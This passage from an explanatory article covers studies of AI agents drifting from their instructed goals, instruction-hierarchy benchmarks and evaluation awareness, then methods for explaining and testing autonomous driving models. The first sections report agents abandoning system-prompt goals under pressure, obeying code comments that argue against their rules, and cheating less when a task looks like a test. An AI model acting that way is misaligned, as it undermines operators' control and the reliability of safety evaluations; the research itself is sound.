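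Menon and colleagues made the first phase 16 or 32 quarters long. The newer models consistently recognised the new goal, and most ended with low drift. Qwen and both versions of Claude did worse. In one run, Qwen wrote that profit was now its only goal and named two of its holdings as prime candidates for sale. It then kept them, giving the reason "I have no explicit sell orders", although the system prompt required it to use all its money, including existing investments, for the current goal.

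The models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini 10 quarters after the switch should have happened. After a first phase of 16 quarters, only GPT-5.1 and the thinking version of Gemini consistently got back to zero drift within 10 quarters, and after a first phase of 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 did. The others put new money into profitable shares but did not sell the low-emission shares they already held.

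Unsold shares strongly affect the drift score. Suppose every quarter brings the same amount of money, share prices stay level, and GPT-4o-mini put everything into low-emission shares for 42 quarters. A successor that invests the next 10 budgets perfectly but sells nothing still has a drift of 42/52, or 0.81. With the shorter first phase of 26 quarters, the drift is 26/36, or 0.72. Some of the extra drift after a longer phase may therefore come from the size of the old portfolio rather than from a stronger habit.

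In the goal-reversal test, the same model pursued profit for 15 quarters. Menon and colleagues then edited the original system prompt to demand low emissions, without adding a message announcing the change. Qwen and the standard version of Claude consistently kept maximising profit. The thinking version of Claude usually switched, and in one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!", although it had followed its instructions until the researchers rewrote them. A human employee who found such a contradiction would probably ask the boss about it.

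The table summarises these tests, along with one in which a user contradicts the system prompt. "No" means the model did not do it consistently.

| Model | Recovers from a drifting transcript | Recovers after a missed switch (32 quarters) | Adopts the reversed goal | Puts the system prompt above a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | yes | yes | yes | always |
| GPT-5-mini | yes | no | yes | always |
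| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | no | no | yes | seldom |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | no | yes | seldom |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | no | no | usually | sometimes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no | no | no | seldom |
| Qwen3-235B | no | no | no | often |

Most of these results are based on ten runs per model. A model that obeys the system prompt 80% of the time would still obey it in all ten runs about one time in nine, so small differences between models' scores are weak evidence that the models differ.

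### Other work, other drift

Menon and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated hospital emergency room, with five runs per model. The agent orders the queue and must put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, whatever their condition. Complaints, threats of bad publicity and reports of deaths put pressure on the agent. Each critical patient has a 20 per cent chance of dying at every step. Drift is the share of pairs of one insured and one uninsured patient that are in the wrong order. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four such pairs. If one uninsured patient is at the front of the queue and the other at the back, two pairs are in the wrong order and the drift is 0.5.

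Most of the newer models also resisted the pressure in the queue test, though less steadily than in the trading test. They recovered from GPT-4o-mini's transcripts much better, however. After a transcript with pressure, only Qwen kept a notable amount of drift, and after a transcript with a missed switch, only Qwen and the standard Gemini failed to recover fully. Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than trading. The switch was also easier to spot, because it came at 5 p.m. on Monday and the agent saw the time every hour, and the agent had no old holdings to sell after it.

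An agent that "drifts" in this test treats the sickest patients first, as in normal triage. The score measures how closely an agent follows its stated goal, even if that goal is bad.

Whether an agent drifts from its instructions also depends on the direction of the pressure. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents twelve tasks each and a rule to follow throughout, while comments in the code argued against the rule. One rule favoured speed over security by telling the agent to rely on a stored login instead of checking it again before sensitive operations. By the ninth task, GPT-5-mini, which had ignored every email about emissions in the trading test, was breaking this rule in all ten runs. It did not drift when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Another agent, Grok Code Fast 1,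 drifted from protecting privacy when comments argued that raw user data was more useful.

Many engineers would want an agent that hesitates to weaken security, but Saebo and colleagues point out that anyone who can add comments to the code could invent a security problem to make the agent disobey legitimate instructions.

### Two opposite faults

Agents in these experiments sometimes switched goals when they shouldn't have, and sometimes failed to switch when they should have. Fixing one fault can make the other worse. An agent trained to keep doing what it has been doing will resist the pension trustee's email but may also miss a real change to its instructions. If developers instead train it to follow the latest request, it will accept a new goal promptly but may also obey a stranger's comment in the code.

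Arike and colleagues found some evidence that a tendency to copy earlier behaviour contributes to both results. Under steady pressure, an agent can score perfectly by repeating what it did in the first quarter, but after a switch, the same tendency keeps it on the old goal. To separate the effect of copying from that of transcript length, they replaced the first phase with a single repeated token (a word or piece of a word), and drift mostly fell well below its usual level. When they instead filled the phase with nonsense replies from the agent, drift rose with the number of replies. Most of the correlations with the models' original drift were not statistically significant, so they call this evidence only suggestive.

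An agent could avoid both faults if it judged a request by who made it. A car waiting behind a school bus should go when the bus driver waves it on, but not when a late passenger shouts at it to hurry. Developers of language models usually rank instructions in the system prompt above the user's, and the user's above those in text the model reads through a tool, such as a web page.

Menon and colleagues tested whether models that follow this ranking more closely also drift less. They set a profit goal in the system prompt, then demanded low emissions in a user message. The results, in the last column of the table, predicted drift poorly. Qwen followed the ranking fairly well but drifted in most of the other tests. Both versions of Gemini usually followed the user message, yet they reliably adopted the reversed goal.

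Newer models follow a simple ranking better, though unevenly. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model versions, including some from 2026.

| Model | Keeps to the system prompt against a user | Keeps to the user's task against tool text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

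When the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override a rule, average compliance on a matched set of tests rose from 78.3 to 93.2 per cent. Menon and colleagues' original prompt did not make clear that money already invested counted as part of the budget. Adding one sentence to say so eliminated GPT-5-mini's remaining drift after a takeover but made little difference to most other models. The unclear prompt therefore caused some of the apparent drift.

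Models still have difficulty with longer rankings of instructions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, gave models conflicting instructions with up to 12 levels of priority. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 per cent of the tasks. One mistake failed the whole task, so a model that got each of six instructions right 87 per cent of the time would pass only about 43 per cent of attempts. But accuracy also fell when Zhang and colleagues added levels without changing the number of instructions to obey, so the longer ranking caused some of the difficulty.

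Both of these benchmarks reward a model for sticking to the higher-ranked instruction, so they would not detect an agent that ignores a legitimate change of mind. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested for this by having a user change a request 60 per cent of the way through a web task. When the user added a requirement, the best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 91 of 165 tasks. When it never received the update, it met the final request in only 22. It clearly used the new information, but it may have failed some of the 74 tasks it didn't complete with the update because they were hard.

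### Mistaking the context for a test

An agent may also change its behaviour because it believes someone is testing it. It should not respond to this context, since developers want the same behaviour either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it studied differed between test prompts and ordinary ones.

Telling a model what a safety test is for seems to affect its behavior more than telling it that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling them that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the test's correct purpose moved their scores substantially in one direction, and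 telling them a wrong purpose moved their scores substantially in the other.

A small experiment on newer models fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts agents to cheat and added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The line reveals that the task is a test and also hints at the test's purpose. The study was quick and covered only one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

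The trading experiments may have the same weakness. Menon and colleagues saw signs in some transcripts that models suspected a test, and they suggest this may have led some models to obey the user over the system prompt. When an invented fund receives a stream of emails attacking its strategy, a model can fairly easily guess that it is being tested on whether it will keep to its goal. A model that passes such a test may keep to its goal less reliably in an ordinary job.

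## Explaining what a vehicle's behaviour depends on

A car that stops behind a signalling school bus may be responding to the lamps or to the yellow paint, and a bystander can't tell which. Engineers can use explanation methods to try to find out. Different methods suit different questions, so an engineer has to decide what to ask before choosing one.

| Question | Method | Typical output for a car stopped behind a bus |
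|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the input mattered? | attention maps, saliency maps, Shapley values | the camera image with the bus highlighted |
| What reason can be put into words? | a text generator trained on human explanations | "The car stops because the bus is loading" |
| What change would have altered the action? | edited images, repeated simulations | "With the lamps off, the car would have driven on" |
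| What was the car trying to do? | policy graphs with intentions | "Intention to stop for the bus: 0.675" |

### Which parts of the input mattered

A *saliency map* colours each part of an image by how strongly it influenced a network's output. Gradient-based methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly, which requires access to the inside of the network. Perturbation-based methods cover or blur one patch at a time and run the network again, so they work on any network. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) classes saliency maps as local explanations, meaning each one explains a single decision, so an engineer has to look at many of them to find a pattern in the vehicle's behaviour.

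Some networks contain an *attention* layer, which produces a map as part of their normal operation. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained such a network to steer from video and then checked its maps:

1. The network turns each frame into a grid of features, with each cell describing one part of the image.
2. The attention layer gives every cell a weight, and the network calculates a steering angle from the weighted features.
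3. Kim and Canny group the heavily weighted cells into regions.
4. They mask each region in turn, run the network again, and keep the region on the map only if the steering changes.

The last step removed some of the highlighted regions because masking them made no difference. A high weight shows that the attention layer passed information on, but later layers may not use it.

Even a corrected map shows only where the important region is. If it highlights a school bus, it doesn't show whether the car relied on the bus's lamps or its paint.

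*Shapley values* can separate the effects of features that an engineer can name and switch on and off. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the output, over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a car stops for a white van 10 per cent of the time, for a white van with flashing lamps 50 per cent, for a school bus with its lamps off 90 per cent, and for a flashing school bus 100 per cent. Flashing lamps add 0.4 to the probability of stopping for the van and 0.1 for the bus, so their Shapley value is 0.25. Looking like a school bus adds 0.8 without the lamps and 0.5 with them, an average of 0.65, so this car depends mostly on the wrong feature. An exact calculation for 20 features needs more than a million combinations, so in practice engineers use approximations.

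### Reasons in words

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) built a system that describes what a car is doing and why. They trained it on BDD-X, a set of nearly 7,000 dashcam videos totalling about 77 hours. Annotators who knew US driving rules marked each change in the car's behaviour and wrote down what the car did and why. A typical pair would be "The car slows down" and "because the light ahead is red".

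One network in the system predicts the car's acceleration and change of course, using an attention layer. A second network writes the description and the reason. Training encourages the second network to attend to the same parts of the image as the first, so that the reason is at least about something the first network may have used. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues also built a version without this link and called its output "rationalizations".

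The BDD-X data has a weakness, because people drove the cars and annotators guessed the drivers' reasons from the video. A network trained on the annotators' sentences learns what an onlooker would say. An onlooker who sees a car stop behind a flashing bus will write "because the bus is loading", regardless of which feature the car responded to. Researchers need separate tests to check the reasons that driving VLAs write out.

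### What would have changed the action

A *counterfactual explanation* identifies a small change to the input that would have led to a different decision. Gajcin and Dusparic describe the usual method, which scores each candidate input on whether it produces that other decision and how little it differs from the original, then searches for the input with the best score.

Searching raw camera pixels for the smallest change that flips the car's decision tends to find faint noise that means nothing to a person. Researchers can avoid this by searching only among realistic images that a generative model can produce. The smallest change that makes the car stop waiting then shows which feature it was using, whether the bus's lamps (if the change turns them off) or its paint (if the change turns the bus white).

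Gajcin and Dusparic argue that this definition, which comes from systems that classify one input at a time, does not suit agents that act over many steps. An agent's action can depend on its goals and plans as well as on what it observes now. For example, a car may keep right because its planned route turns right in 200 metres. Changing the destination would reveal this, but editing the camera image might never do so.

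Simulators allow changes of this kind, and they can also change what other road users do. An earlier method called CEMA uses a probabilistic model to simulate variations of a scene and identify the most important causes of an action. Such a model is not always available. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, therefore have a language model choose what to simulate. Their system, AXIS, works as follows:

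1. A user asks a question, such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?"
2. AXIS converts the recorded scene into text, including vehicle positions and named manoeuvres.
3. The language model sends the simulator a query. It can add a vehicle, remove one, make one act differently from a chosen moment, or ask what one was doing at a given time.
4. The simulator runs the changed scene, with the planners still driving every vehicle that the query did not alter, and returns the result.
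5. The model drafts an explanation, then sends another query or stops. After at most ten rounds, it writes a final answer.

In one scene, vehicle 1 was merging into vehicle 0's path. The language model DeepSeek-R1 had the simulator prevent the merge and, separately, remove vehicle 1. In both cases, vehicle 0 had no reason to change lanes, so the model named the merge as the cause of the lane change.

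Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios. Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged the explanations, partly by comparing them with ones the researchers had written. On a five-point scale, AXIS raised the correctness score by 0.2 to 0.6 points over the same models without a simulator. The judge also picked out the vehicle's goal more accurately with AXIS explanations from four of the models. It predicted the vehicle's next action more accurately for two models and less accurately for three.

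These gains are less certain than they look. Gyevnár and colleagues scored AXIS on its best explanation from several rounds, whereas the plain model explained each scene only once. The percentages are also consistent with a test of only 22 questions per model, in which case an improvement from 59 to 73 per cent would mean three more correct answers. The judge also often marked explanations down for omitting exact times and distances, details that people may not want. Running the planner again still gives better evidence about a cause than a language model's guess, provided the simulated road users react as real ones would.

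### What the car was trying to do

A *policy graph* is a map of observed behaviour. To build one, a researcher sorts each moment of a recording into a described situation and each movement into a named action. The situations become nodes, and the edges record how often each situation was followed by a particular action and a particular next situation. Building the graph requires only recordings, so the researcher doesn't need access to the car's software.

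A basic policy graph can answer questions such as "What does the car do near a stop sign?" but contains nothing about purposes. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, add purposes in the form of desires and intentions. They describe each situation with 11 predicates:

| Predicate | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Velocity | stopped, slow, medium, high |
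| Steering | forward, left, right |
| Lane position | aligned, opposite, on a line or divider, none |
| Progress along the lane | start, middle, end, intersection, none |
| Next intersection | left, right, straight, none |
| Stop area nearby | stop sign, yield sign, yield before turning, none |
| Crosswalk nearby | yes, no |
| Traffic light nearby | yes, no |
| Pedestrian nearby | yes, no |
| Two-wheeler nearby | yes, no |
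| Other relevant objects nearby | yes, no |

These values allow 122,880 combinations, but a school bus would count only as a relevant object, along with vans and traffic cones, so a graph built from these predicates could not show whether a car had stopped for the bus's lamps.

The researchers then write down *desires* that might explain the driving. Each desire d has a set of situations S_d in which the car could fulfil it, and a set of actions A_d that would do so. Montese and colleagues wrote nine safe desires and four unsafe ones, including these:

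| Desire | Situations | Actions that fulfil it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | moving forward, aligned with the lane, no turn planned | go straight, accelerate or brake |
| Let a pedestrian cross | moving near a crosswalk with a pedestrian ahead | brake or stop |
| Approach a stop sign | moving near a stop sign, no relevant traffic light | brake or stop |
| Ignore a stop sign | moving near a stop sign, no relevant traffic light | anything except braking or stopping |

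The *intention value* I_d(s) is the probability that a car in situation s will go on to fulfil desire d. It is the sum of the probabilities of all paths through the graph that start at s and end with an action from A_d in a situation from S_d. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, gives the probability of each step along a path as

P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

which is the chance that the car takes action a, multiplied by the chance that this leads to situation s′.

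In a made-up example, a graph for a car meeting a school bus needs only three nodes: "far" from the signalling bus, "near" it, and "clear" of it. The desire is to stop for the bus, and the car fulfils it by braking when it is "near".

| Situation | Action | Next situation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| far | drive | near | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 |
| far | drive | far | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 |
| far | turn off the street | clear | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
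| near | brake | desire fulfilled | 0.9 |
| near | drive | clear | 0.1 |

From "near", the intention value is 0.9. From "far", the shortest successful path is to drive up to the bus and brake, with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The car may also spend one extra step in "far", which gives a path with probability 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.108, or two extra steps, and so on. The sum of all these paths is

I(far) = 0.54 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + …) = 0.54 / 0.8 = 0.675

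From "clear", the value is zero, because no path leads back to the bus.

Montese and colleagues attribute an intention to the car when the value is at least 0.5. In this graph, a car far from the bus already counts as intending to stop for it. A higher threshold makes each attribution more reliable but leaves more of the driving unexplained.

Montese acknowledges in the 2026 paper that the value mixes what the agent wants with what its surroundings allow. Suppose the car never turns off the street, but the bus cancels its signal before the car arrives just as often as the car turned off before. The intention value is still 0.675, although the missed stops are now due to the bus rather than the car. Montese proposes calculating the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil the desire. This is 1 in the original graph and 0.75 in the changed one, so it distinguishes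 the two cases.

Researchers can query the finished graph with three questions. "What do you intend to do?" returns every desire whose value passes the threshold. "Why would you take this action?" returns the desires whose values the action is likely to raise. "How do you plan to fulfil this intention?" returns the best path to a situation where the car can fulfil it.

### Results from 830 drives

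Montese and colleagues applied the method to nuScenes, a public dataset that nuTonomy, the company behind rulebooks, recorded in Boston and Singapore. It contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, with detailed maps and objects labelled in two frames per second (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019, *nuScenes*). Montese (2024) explains in a thesis, *Policy Graphs and Theory of Mind for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, that only 830 scenes were usable because 150 had no public labels, 15 lacked data from the car's internal network, and five had faulty position measurements.

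| Desire | Share of time with the intention | Fulfilled once attributed |
|---|---|---|
| Any desire | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |
| Let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |

Montese and colleagues take the first row as evidence that much of the driving is interpretable and that the explanations are reliable. Part of this result follows from the definitions. The right-hand column averages the probability of fulfilment only over situations where that probability passed 0.5, so it could not have been below 50 per cent. It was also calculated from the graph of these same drives, so the 92 per cent does not measure how well the graph predicts new ones. Most of the attributed intentions were to keep lane, and a car moving along its lane fulfils that desire by going straight, accelerating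 or braking.

When the car had an unsafe intention, it nearly always had a safe one too. For example, a driver who goes straight past a stop sign is also keeping lane. The shares for safe and unsafe desires add up to 81.6 per cent, but the share for any desire is 75.7 per cent, so the car had both kinds of intention at once for 5.9 per cent of the time. That is nearly all of the 6.2 per cent of the time when it had an unsafe intention.

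Under these definitions, a vehicle can even approach and ignore the same stop sign. A careful driver might coast for half a second, brake, stop, and then pull away while still close to the sign. Braking fulfils the desire to approach the sign, while coasting or pulling away fulfils the desire to ignore it. The 3.2 per cent is therefore not evidence that anybody ran a stop sign. The scenes are also a poor guide to how often anything happens on ordinary roads, because nuTonomy hand-picked interesting ones, including some with jaywalkers and other dangerous situations.

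### Other explanations for the same results

The nuScenes maps show where traffic lights are but not what colour they were, so Montese and colleagues assumed that every light was red. In 16.4 per cent of the cases where the graph attributed to the car an intention to brake or stop at a light, the car did neither. Montese and colleagues put most of these cases down to green lights, but the data don't show which were green lights and which were violations.

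The night results looked more serious. By day, the graph attributed an intention to approach a stop sign 2.6 per cent of the time and an intention to ignore one 3.6 per cent of the time. At night, both figures were zero. Montese and colleagues suggest that the cause could be limits in the vehicle's vision, errors in the stop-sign labels, or night routes without stop signs.

The definitions rule out the first of these. A car moving near a stop sign either brakes or does something else, so the values for approaching and ignoring must add up to at least 1 there, and at least one of them must reach 0.5. If both intentions are absent at night, the night recordings contained practically no cars moving near a labelled stop sign. Poor vision would have produced more ignored signs, so the cause must be the routes or the labels. Caesar and colleagues report that only 11.6 per cent of the labelled frames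 come from night driving, which would be about half an hour of the 830 drives, so such a gap is not surprising.

An automated vision system was not to blame either, because people were driving. The original nuScenes paper says that the data came from an autonomous vehicle approved for public roads, but it does not say who drove. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with Caesar as a co-author, says that the cars were "driven non-autonomously by expert drivers".

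So the results describe professional human drivers in a car that carried an automated vehicle's sensors, and aren't evidence of whether an automated system ignores stop signs or overlooks them at night. The method needs only observed behaviour, so it would also work on recordings of a car driving itself, but we can't tell from the 830 drives how useful its explanations would be there.

The method did expose a fault in the data, a useful result that doesn't depend on who was driving. In scene 1084, the car joins a main road and starts moving into a lane on its left. Another vehicle cuts in without signalling, and the car brakes almost to a halt. In the graph, the intention to change lanes appeared only after the manoeuvre had begun on video. Montese and colleagues traced the delay to a lane divider on the road that is missing from the nuScenes map.

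The same scene shows that the graph cannot explain an action by a desire that is missing from its list. The graph's explanation for the braking was that it had a 20 per cent chance of slightly increasing the car's intention to move left, by 0.008. Anyone watching would say that the driver braked to avoid a crash, but the researchers had not included avoiding other vehicles among the 13 desires. They suggest adding it, but the list would still omit any goal that nobody expected the car to learn, and those are the goals that most need explaining.

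### What people want from an explanation

One advantage of methods that describe purposes is that people explain driving this way themselves. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) showed 54 people short animations of traffic and asked them to explain what a blue car did. The questions covered a plain description, the car's reasons for its choice, the influences on it, and changes that would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated all the explanations except the plain descriptions.

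People rated explanations of the car's reasons or influences slightly higher than those about changes to the scene. Explanations that mentioned the car's goals or intentions received higher ratings for quality and trust, whichever question the writer had answered, and mentioning them was the strongest predictor of both ratings. Even when asked only for a description, people used phrases about purpose, such as "waited to", in 38 per cent of their answers. Whether the researchers had called the blue car self-driving made no detectable difference.

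This is weaker evidence against counterfactual explanations than it may seem. The question asked people to change the scene, which led to answers such as "If there were no pedestrians, the car could have sped up". The researchers point out that a different counterfactual, "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit them", expresses a purpose. An engineer looking for a fault may also need the explanation that passengers find unsatisfying.

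In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025), Molaei, Robert and Banovic showed 17 people videos of uneventful drives, near-crashes and crashes, and invited them to ask the car questions of their own choosing. The participants asked over 300 questions, and a researcher typed the car's replies.

| What they wanted | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To repair trust after an incident | 23.9% | "Was anyone hurt?" |
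| To learn what the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "How often can you detect road signs?" |
| To diagnose what had happened | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
| To contest a decision | 18.5% | "Can you slow down?" |
| To know the car's situation and status | 15.5% | "What is the speed limit?" |

Few people explicitly asked "why not" or "what if". Many questions were about damage, injuries or the state of the car's sensors, and none of the methods in this section would answer them. One participant asked why the car had changed lanes, then asked whether it had been hit and whether it had been going too slowly.

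In a second study, 83 people watched videos of crashes and near-crashes and then took a quiz about what had happened. The median score was 57 per cent for those who saw only the videos, 58 for those who could also question a language model, and 65 for those given a written explanation, whether or not they could ask questions afterwards. People who could only ask questions often didn't ask about the events in the quiz. However, the quiz and the written explanations came from the same expert notes, so some of the improvement may be because people remembered the text. The language model was about 95 per cent accurate when people asked about the scene, but only 48 to 61 per cent accurate on other questions, such as how automated cars work in general.

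These videos also showed human drivers, although Molaei and colleagues told participants that the car was driving itself. The explanations attributed the human drivers' mistakes to the car. For one near-crash, the language model's explanation was that the car had come too close to the vehicle ahead because its attention was "focused on communication".

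## Testing whether an explanation is true

Suppose a driving VLA stops behind a school bus and writes, "Stop because the bus's lamps are flashing." The sentence is a *faithful explanation* if the lamps actually caused the stop. If the car would have stopped for any large yellow vehicle, the sentence is only plausible. An engineer can find out by changing one thing at a time:

1. Replace the sentence with a harmless rewording, such as "Halt, since the bus has its lights flashing", and have the model plan its path again. Any movement of the path shows how sensitive the model is to wording alone.
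2. Replace the sentence with one that has a different meaning, such as "Continue, because the bus's lamps are off". If the path moves no more than it did for the rewording, it doesn't depend on what the sentence means.
3. Edit the camera images so that the lamps are off, and let the model write new reasoning and plan a new path. If the original sentence was true, both should change.

| After switching the lamps off | The car drives on | The car still stops |
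|---|---|---|
| The new reasoning no longer mentions flashing lamps | the original reason may well be true | something else caused the stop, perhaps the yellow paint |
| The reasoning still mentions flashing lamps | the lamps mattered, but the text did not track them | neither output depends on the lamps |

Editing the explanation tests whether it affects the car's driving, while changing the scene tests whether the cause it names does. The lamps might cause both the stop and the sentence explaining it, even if the sentence has no effect on the stop. The sentence would then name the right cause, but editing it would not change the car's path.

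### The randomisation tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) presents an influential early version of this idea, arguing that a saliency map can help to debug a network only if the map changes when the network does. Its simplest example is the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for which a gradient-based explanation is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂). If x₁ stands for a bus's lamps and x₂ for its paint, weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give a map that highlights the paint. With random new weights of 0.7 and 0.2, the map should highlight the lamps, and a method that still highlights the paint is not describing the network.

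Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of real networks, cumulatively through the layers and one layer at a time. A second test compares the maps from a normal network with those from one trained on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, gave maps that depended on neither the weights nor the training data. A map that only outlines the objects in a picture can look convincing and still fail these tests.

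The tests also have faults. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results on the weight test depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images were built so that only one of several objects determined the label. Passing also proves little, because a map can depend on the network and still highlight the wrong cause, and nobody knows what the correct map is for an ordinary photograph.

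Other researchers have since applied both tests to object detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023). In *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*, Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025) took the failures as a reason to build cars that produce an action and a written explanation in the same pass through the network. They said this "eliminates potential mismatches", but tests from 2026 contradict that claim.

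### Changing the written reasoning

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, October 2026) tested four driving VLAs that connect their reasoning to the planned path in different ways. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then its movements as one sequence. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 write a single sentence, and a separate network then generates the path from the model's internal record of the images and the sentence. ORION answers several questions about the scene and condenses the result into one planning signal.

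Manalu and colleagues replaced each model's reasoning in five ways:

| Edit | Replacement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | nothing | an empty string |
| Filler | meaningless tokens of the same length | a column of full stops |
| Swap | the decision from another scene | "slow down" for speed bumps becomes "accelerate" to keep up with a vehicle |
| Mistake | a language model's rewrite with a different decision | "nudge left" becomes "nudge right" |
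| Negate | a fixed template that reverses the decision | "stop" for a pedestrian becomes "the path ahead is clear" |

For each edit, they measured the average distance between the new path and the one planned from the original reasoning. They then subtracted the same measurement for a paraphrase. If a mistaken sentence moved a path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.3, the effect of the meaning would be 0.6 metres. To compare models, they divided this by how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. Their figures give these percentages:

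| Model and test scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |

The paths of AutoVLA and ORION changed more when the reasoning text was missing or meaningless than when it was false. Their paths depend on having something in the reasoning slot, but much less on what it means. By contrast, deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning changed its path no more than paraphrasing it did, while changing the meaning moved the path by 14 to 19 per cent of the camera effect.

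Manalu and colleagues call this a weak link. The three meaning-changing edits moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by about half a metre on average and its endpoint by 1.6 to 2.1 metres, which could matter if a child were crossing nearby. Blanking every camera is a drastic change, so 19 per cent of its effect is not negligible. But these figures measure only how far the path moved, and a path could move two metres without following the new instruction.

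Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined ORION more closely in *VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber. They took a piece of ORION's reasoning that had made the car brake and inserted it at every step of another drive. This shortened the planned path at 81.9 per cent of steps. Inserting the same words in random order shortened it at 81.4 per cent of steps, and inserting only the word "depicts", repeated, shortened it at 90.4 per cent. ORION's text affected the path through some learned association with particular words, not through its meaning. A test that only deleted or replaced the reasoning could have mistaken this for an influence of the stated reason.

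### Whether the car goes the way it says

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited reasoning with the path the model planned alongside it. For scenes in which a model had committed to left or right, they checked which side the path ended on.

| Model and test scenes | Path ended on the stated side | Median sideways gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
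| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

A match between a model's stated reasoning and its driving is poor evidence that the reasoning causes the driving. Despite AutoVLA's good score, edits to the meaning of its reasoning hardly changed its path. The model also receives a driving instruction such as "turn left", and both the text and the path may follow from that instruction. Nguyen and colleagues found the same thing in ORION. Its stated intention to speed up or slow down matched its driving better than Alpamayo's did, although its text had no meaningful influence on the driving.

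The result for Alpamayo-1.5 is no better than chance, but the measure is probably too harsh, because a car that nudges left around a parked van on a right-hand bend will still end up to the right of where it was heading. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) assessed Alpamayo-1.5's paths against the lane instead. It collected 150 outputs and excluded the 50 whose reasoning was unreliable, mostly because it described something that the images did not support. Among the 100 with sound reasoning, the path matched the stated manoeuvre in 74 cases and did not in 26. These figures cover braking and lane keeping as well as moves to the side, so the two results are not directly comparable.

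### Removing an object from the scene

Manalu and colleagues changed the scene by taking the object cited as the reason in a model's explanation and erasing it from every camera image. They compared three editing tools and chose the one that also removed shadows, reflections and glare, since the red glow of a car's tail lights would still reveal the car after it was erased. Human raters gave the tool's results 4.61 out of 5. The team obtained usable edits for 157 objects cited in Alpamayo-1.5's explanations, 164 in Alpamayo-R1's and 104 in AutoVLA's.

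The new reasoning consistently left out the erased object, so the text does depend on the images. But the planned path did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but planned almost the same path as before. Manalu and colleagues give examples of this mismatch but do not report how often it occurs.

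### Objects that matter and objects that are only visible

A model might also misunderstand which objects ought to affect its driving. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, a benchmark from September 2026, sort the visible objects in a scene into three groups:

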